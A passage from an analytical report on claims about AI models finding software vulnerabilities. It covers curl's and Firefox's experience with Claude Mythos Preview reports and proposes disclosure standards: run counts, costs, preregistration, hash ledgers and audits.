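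Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, since he saw no sign that it was much better than the AI tools curl had already used. One confirmed result out of five is very little evidence for an accuracy rate, as the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. By then, those other tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones.

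curl joined OSS Scanner in late October and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on 5 November. Early coverage used an incomplete count, made when the maintainers had analysed 34 reports and decided that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg later gave verdicts on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
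| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The true-positive rate was 91% counting every report of a real flaw, close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but 11% counting only the reports that the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The one completely wrong report proposed a patch that would have created the flaw the report described.

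The figure is only 11% partly because curl has been raising its requirements for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, much more than the roughly 43% in reports curl received earlier in the year. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, so the disagreement at curl was over whether they were minor vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs. Those ratings also explain why the batch looks so different from the penetration testers' 97 findings, which were all rated high or critical.

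A confirmation rate also gives every finding the same weight. In September, curl's maintainers moved their next release to an earlier date because of one flaw, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg credits Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used OSS Scanner, with the finding. The maintainers rated its severity high, and Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021. They consider a successful attack very difficult, but that one report probably did more for curl's users than the 45 that arrived in November.

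It also qualifies the result from May. According to that report, the model found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in a scan that covered HTTP/2, the protocol involved in this flaw. If the flaw was already in the code by then, the scan missed curl's most serious bug in years.

The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In the months before late October, curl received hundreds of reports, all of which involved AI in some way. The maintainers were so overloaded that they changed their rules on 26 October. They now ask people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others can help assess them, although this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. Stenberg says that invented reports have almost disappeared, which makes the rest harder to ignore. After the November batch, he wondered whether curl should stay in the programme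 if the findings remained so trivial.

### Why neither curl nor Firefox is typical

Mozilla's experience with Firefox 150 appears to be the opposite of curl's. Critics cite curl, while Anthropic cites the 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed as evidence for the model.

Stenberg counted everything in the reports and then removed what the maintainers rejected, while Mozilla counted only the bugs it had fixed. Mozilla's figure of 271 therefore can't be used to calculate a true positive rate, but it is strong evidence that the model found many real bugs, because Mozilla's engineers judged each of them worth fixing.

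The two projects also have different standards for what counts as a vulnerability. Mozilla will rate a memory error as serious without an exploit, which is sensible for a browser that runs code from any website its user visits. The maintainers of curl ask whether anyone would use the combination of options that causes the problem. Many of the reports they receive depend on sequences that no real program would use. The same kind of memory error could well get a high rating in Firefox and count as an ordinary bug in curl.

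Each project is also unusual in how it had been searched for bugs. Few open-source projects have paid security engineers who could build a scaffold as Mozilla's did. curl is small by comparison, and years of fuzzing, paid audits and AI scans had removed most of its easier bugs. SecurityWeek adds that nobody has publicly reported an attack using any of the 188 CVEs curl had published by May, and that its flaws are hard to exploit in practice.

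Other maintainers have been more positive than Stenberg. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can verify them immediately. OpenSSL is also heavily searched for vulnerabilities and has experienced staff, so his opinion doesn't represent small volunteer projects either.

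Stenberg expects projects that have never used AI tools to find many flaws when they start, whether they use Mythos or a competitor.

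## What developers should disclose with a vulnerability-finding claim

Many disputes over these results concern numbers that developers could probably find in their own records, such as how many runs they made, what the failed runs cost and how many candidates they discarded. Outsiders can't reconstruct those numbers, especially for a model that only selected partners may use. Researchers have proposed a standard set of figures to publish with each campaign. Government bodies have also issued guidance on testing AI models, but it mostly covers other kinds of test.

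### A list of 16 reporting fields

The most detailed proposal is in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, May 2026). It calls for every report on an AI-assisted search to include 16 pieces of information, which the table sorts into four groups.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Search effort | Number of runs and cost of the failed ones; time to the first useful finding; engineering work on the scaffold |
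| Filtering | Raw candidates; candidates left after removing duplicates; reports sent to maintainers; reports reviewed per accepted finding |
| Confirmation | Accepted findings; severity ratings; whether an attacker could exploit them; supporting evidence; patches and tests |
| Cost | Computing and tools; hours spent validating findings; hours spent assessing their impact; hours of maintainers' time |

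The list includes the time to the first useful finding because a system that recognises a bug after someone points it at the right part of a program has skipped much of the work. It includes engineering work for a similar reason. If engineers spend a month building a scaffold for one type of memory error, the system may do very well on that type and no better than before on others. Readers who see only the results may credit the model with skill that comes partly from the scaffold.

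For open-source software, the authors think the most important measure is the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Suppose one system sends 100 reports that take three hours each to handle and lead to 30 fixes, while another sends 20 reports that take two hours each and lead to 15 fixes. The first system produces twice as many fixes, but the second produces almost four times as many per hour, so a volunteer project might reasonably prefer it.

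Pesoli and Cavallaro work at Bynario, a company the paper cites as an early example of AI-assisted vulnerability work. This gives them some interest in shifting attention from the laboratories' models to the systems built around them, but their list would also apply to Bynario's own claims.

The list omits how the developer chose its targets, when it decided to stop, and how it picked the candidates that people reviewed. A developer that ran 20 campaigns could fill in all 16 fields for its best three and leave out the rest. The list also omits how many times each bug was found, which readers need to estimate how many bugs the search missed. Developers could add these four items with very little effort.

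### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) describes the guide as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, says the draft gives advice on statistical uncertainty, sharing results for individual test items, and qualifying claims, but treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted repeated trials to be a basic requirement. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times because two models with the same average score can fail in different ways. A team can plan around failures only if the model fails the same tasks each time.

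The draft also addresses budgets. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that its protocols set fixed limits, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an AI agent, so that no system can win just by using more computing power. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

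Government institutes in nine countries and the European Union give more specific advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running several trials per item and reporting a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty. Evaluators should also state how they combined the trials, since pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, while an average measures how often a single trial does.

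Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out the abilities an evaluator wants to measure. The network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and never to tune on the items they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 known bugs, that would leave about 25 for the test, and if the model found around half of them, the 95% interval would be about 40 percentage points wide. A developer with few bugs should probably keep a larger share for the test.

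This guidance doesn't fully fit vulnerability searches, which are usually agentic, meaning that a model uses tools over many steps. The network leaves agentic evaluations out of scope, although it considers many of its practices applicable to them. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, vulnerability searches also have no answer key when the bugs are unknown, so the developer has to report how many candidates remain unchecked.

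The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets three requirements for testing a model: internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity (it applies to real conditions) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone repeats the test). A result from a single lucky run would be unlikely to meet these requirements, but none of them sets a minimum number of runs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify how many trials to run, how to report uncertainty or how to elicit a model's abilities. A developer could follow both texts and still announce a number of vulnerabilities without saying how many runs it took to find them.

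A developer that uses a bug hunt to measure a model's capabilities should report it as a measurement. For example, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview's capabilities by having it search for new zero-days. A developer that claims only to have found some bugs could reasonably object that its search was a service to software users and not an evaluation.

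### What each claim requires

A developer that claims only that a bug exists needs to give the affected version, an input or series of steps that triggers the bug, and the result that someone reproducing it should see, but it doesn't need to publish a run count. For a logic bug, which may not crash anything, it also has to say which rule the software broke. If the developer calls the bug a vulnerability, it should explain how an attacker could reach it and say who confirmed it.

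Developers who claim a success rate should report the total number of runs, on targets they chose before seeing any results. The UK's AI Security Institute gives such counts for its tests of whether a model can attack a simulated network. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Readers can use those counts to calculate 95% confidence intervals of 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, which are wide enough to show that the success rates are very uncertain.

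Run counts matter just as much when the claim is a number of bugs. Cloudflare reported that one run of an early version of its scanner found only about half the bugs that several runs did. If one developer reports 40 bugs from ten runs and a competitor reports 25 from one run, their systems may be equally good.

To compare two models, a developer has to give both the same targets and budget, and run both on patched code to see whether they report bugs that are no longer there. The network distinguishes between generating answers and scoring them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. In that case, the developer should spend the same effort on tuning each model and report that effort.

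An estimated total, such as "thousands more vulnerabilities", requires a random sample of the unchecked candidates. Reviewers can still give priority to severe bugs. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 candidates and rated 2,000 of them severe. Reviewers check 200 random candidates from the severe group and find that 160 are real, then check 200 from the rest and find that 100 are real. The estimated total is 5,600 real bugs (1,600 rated severe and 4,000 others), with a 95% interval of about 5,000 to 6,200. If the reviewers had checked only the severe group and applied its 80% rate to all the candidates, they would have estimated 8,000.

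The developer also has to define "real", since the valid share of curl's November reports ranged from 11% to 91% depending on the definition. The developer should publish the number of genuine flaws, the number that were new to the maintainer, and the number that the maintainer considered vulnerabilities, so that readers can use the one that suits their purpose.

### Plans made in advance and campaigns that find nothing

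A developer can rule out several kinds of selection by writing down its plan before it starts, which researchers call preregistration. The network describes it as best practice for AI evaluations, with evaluators documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before they begin setting up the model for testing.

The plan for a vulnerability campaign should list the targets, or a rule for choosing them, and the versions of the model and scaffold. It should also set the number of runs or a spending limit, describe how people will choose candidates to review, and define success. A stopping rule is particularly important because a team that stops at its first success will tend to overestimate its success rate. For example, the team could commit in the plan to 1,000 runs on each of 20 projects, whatever it finds.

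Preregistration shouldn't prevent anyone from following a promising lead, because an unplanned search can prove that a bug exists just as well as a planned one. If a model finds a serious bug outside the planned targets, the developer should report it to the maintainer but leave it out of the success rate.

The developer must also report campaigns that found nothing. Suppose it spends $20,000 on each of 20 projects and finds one serious flaw in each of three of them. If it describes only those three campaigns, finding a serious flaw appears to cost $20,000. Including the other 17 raises the cost to about $133,000 per flaw.

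Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro warn that organisations are much less likely to publish failed campaigns, abandoned methods or very high false-alarm rates than successes. The public record may therefore make these searches look cheaper and more reliable than they are. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects but has published both a run count and a total cost for only two of its searches for unknown bugs, on OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those two were typical.

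Announcing the targets in advance tells attackers where a powerful model is about to search. A developer can avoid this by publishing a hash of the plan first and the plan itself later.

### What a published hash proves

Anthropic already publishes hashes of its individual findings. It first records each finding in a file that includes the project, the code version, the bug's location, a technical description, severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. The format fixes the order and spacing of the entries, so the same information always produces exactly the same file.

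Anthropic then applies SHA-3-512, a public algorithm that turns a file of any length into a 512-bit number called a hash, usually written as 128 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash.

Before notifying the maintainer, Anthropic publishes only the hash and the date. After sending the report, it adds the discovery date, the status and the severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug and publishes the original file. Anyone can then check whether the file's hash matches the one on the ledger.

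If a file's hash matches the one Anthropic published, the file existed at the time of publication and hasn't changed since. For example, Anthropic can't have raised Claude's original severity rating after seeing the maintainer's verdict. But the hash contains no date, so outsiders who don't want to rely on Anthropic's date need a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

A match doesn't prove that the bug is real or show how hard it was to find. Anthropic's format has no field for the number of runs or their cost. A developer could make 10,000 runs, write up only the 50 best candidates, and pass every check. But the ledger is permanent, so if a developer published hashes of hundreds of guesses and mentioned only those that turned out to be right, readers would see how many entries it had withdrawn or never revealed.

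The same method would work for whole campaigns. A developer could publish a hash of its plan before starting, and a hash of the complete list of runs and results when it finishes. It should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could hash likely plans, such as "OpenBSD, 1,000 runs", and check whether any match the published hash.

Developers would also have to number their plans and keep every hash on the list. Otherwise, a developer could register 50 plans and reveal only the five that went well. The hashes cover only registered campaigns, so an auditor looking for unregistered ones would have to compare the registered plans with the developer's records of computer use.

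### The OpenBSD claim as a full disclosure

Anthropic could have summarised its best-known result using only published figures: "In about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, Claude Mythos Preview found one critical flaw, which OpenBSD's developers have patched, and several dozen other findings." This is almost as short as the headlines, and it includes the main denominator, the number of runs. A full disclosure would also fill in the gaps in this table.

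| Item | Public information |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Claude Mythos Preview, with a simple scaffold that starts runs on different files |
| Engineering work on the scaffold | Not given |
| Other targets searched in the same way | Several named, no complete list |
| Stopping rule | Not given |
| Number of runs | About 1,000 |
| Runs on each file | Not given |
| Total model cost | Under $20,000 |
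| Runs that found the critical flaw | One described, which cost under $50 |
| Candidates before and after removing duplicates | Not given |
| Candidates rejected by the model's own review | Not given |
| Other findings | "Several dozen" |
| Other findings confirmed, and by whom | Not given |
| Severity of the other findings | None more critical than the main flaw, otherwise not given |
| Number of times each bug turned up | Not given |
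| Hours of human review | Not given |

The number of runs on each file may be the most useful missing figure. If ten runs started on the file with the critical flaw and one found it, the success rate on that file was about 10%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 45%. If only one run started there, the model succeeded on its only attempt. Readers need this number to judge how likely the model is to find a similar bug elsewhere.

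Anthropic could probably fill in most of the table from its logs, except for the number of confirmed findings and the hours of review. Those depend on people having checked the findings and recorded their time. "Not recorded" would be an acceptable answer for the hours, because readers would at least know that the $20,000 excludes them.

The suggested summary also omits the flaw's age. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue that age is a poor measure of a finding, because an old bug may be harmless, or private researchers may have known about it for years. They go a little too far in saying that age provides almost no information, because a flaw that survived decades of expert review was probably harder to notice than most. But a bug can also survive because nobody looked at that part of the code, so "27-year-old" can't replace a success rate.

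### Objections to disclosure

Embargoes don't usually prevent a developer from publishing totals. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), an account of a project to improve open-source software, the security company Trail of Bits counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports, of which maintainers had closed 19 with a fix. The company says this is an undercount, because it sent other reports privately and most of those are still secret. It could have added the number of private reports without naming the projects, as Anthropic does on its dashboard.

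Publishing the number of unpatched flaws in a small project can put it at risk. If a laboratory announced that one little-known library had 12 critical unpatched flaws, attackers would know where to look. The laboratory could publish a combined total for several projects first, then the breakdown by project once the flaws are patched. Anthropic already has a timetable for releasing technical details, and it could release each project's run count and cost at the same time.

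Developers may also worry that publishing success rates and costs would help attackers plan. This is a reasonable concern about some details, such as which prompts work best or which kinds of software yield the most bugs for the money, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the cost of failed runs. Laboratories have already published figures such as $50 for the successful OpenBSD run and under $2,000 for a Linux exploit. An attacker who reads only those figures will underestimate the cost of the work, so publishing the cost of failed runs would make it look less attractive.

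Trade secrets can justify withholding the scaffold's code, the prompts and exact spending. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro designed their fields so that developers could report them as campaign totals, without revealing private prompts or exploit details. A range is often precise enough, and outsiders have found "under $20,000" very useful.

If some information can't be public, a developer could hire an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential. The auditor would read the complete run logs, check the published totals against them, and look for campaigns that the developer left out. The auditor, not the developer, should choose which candidates to review, because the developer could pick the best ones. The auditor could then publish a single page that lists the totals checked and anything the developer withheld. That page should also disclose that the developer paid for the audit, because readers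 would still have to trust the auditor.

An audit is especially valuable when a developer restricts access to its model. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro point out that outsiders then can't measure the false alarm rate or the burden on maintainers. Restricting access may well be right for safety, but it leaves the developer and its partners as the only source of evidence.

The cost of human review is a more serious obstacle. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking the 112 Firefox reports would have cost $5,600 to $56,000. Checking a random sample of 400 candidates would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and reviewers would spend time on minor candidates while severe ones waited.

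A large laboratory can afford this, but a small company or an academic group may not. A smaller group could check 100 candidates for a quarter of the price and report a wider interval, or not estimate a total. Most of the other fields need no human review, because software can count the runs, costs and candidates. Developers shouldn't ask volunteer maintainers to keep timesheets, though, so they may have to leave the field for maintainers' hours blank for many projects.

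### When one success is enough

Some security researchers would say that most of these figures are irrelevant to risk, because an attacker needs only one working vulnerability, however many runs fail. They would instead measure the chance of at least one success within a realistic budget. That budget may be small. *Revelio*, an account of an AI scanning tool by its developers, describes a one-hour scan that costs $300 and can find several bugs serious enough for a CVE. An attacker with $20,000 could pay for 66 such scans.

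This argument is right about what matters to an attacker, and a laboratory deciding whether to release a model should pay close attention to pass@k. But pass@k can't be interpreted without k, so the argument supports publishing the number of runs. Developers should also publish the budget in dollars, because attackers can choose between models. Suppose a new model costs $20 per run and has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain bug each time, while an older one costs $2 per run and has a 0.1% chance. With $2,000, an attacker could run the new model 100 times and have a 39% chance of success, or run the old one 1,000 times and have a 63% chance. The new model is five times as likely to find the bug in a single run, but releasing it would add little risk from this attacker if the old one is already available.

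A single successful campaign is also poor evidence of how often others would succeed. Anthropic's OpenBSD search found a critical flaw on a budget of under $20,000, but one success in one attempt is consistent with a wide range of success rates. Ten campaigns on different operating systems would give a much better estimate, at a total cost of up to $200,000.

The developer could learn more from the campaigns it has already paid for by counting successes within smaller groups of runs. If several of the thousand OpenBSD runs had found critical flaws, the developer could use the logs to estimate an attacker's chance of finding one with 100 runs, which would cost about $2,000. An attacker also has to recognise the successful run, so the developer should say whether a crash oracle identified it or experts had to search through false alarms.
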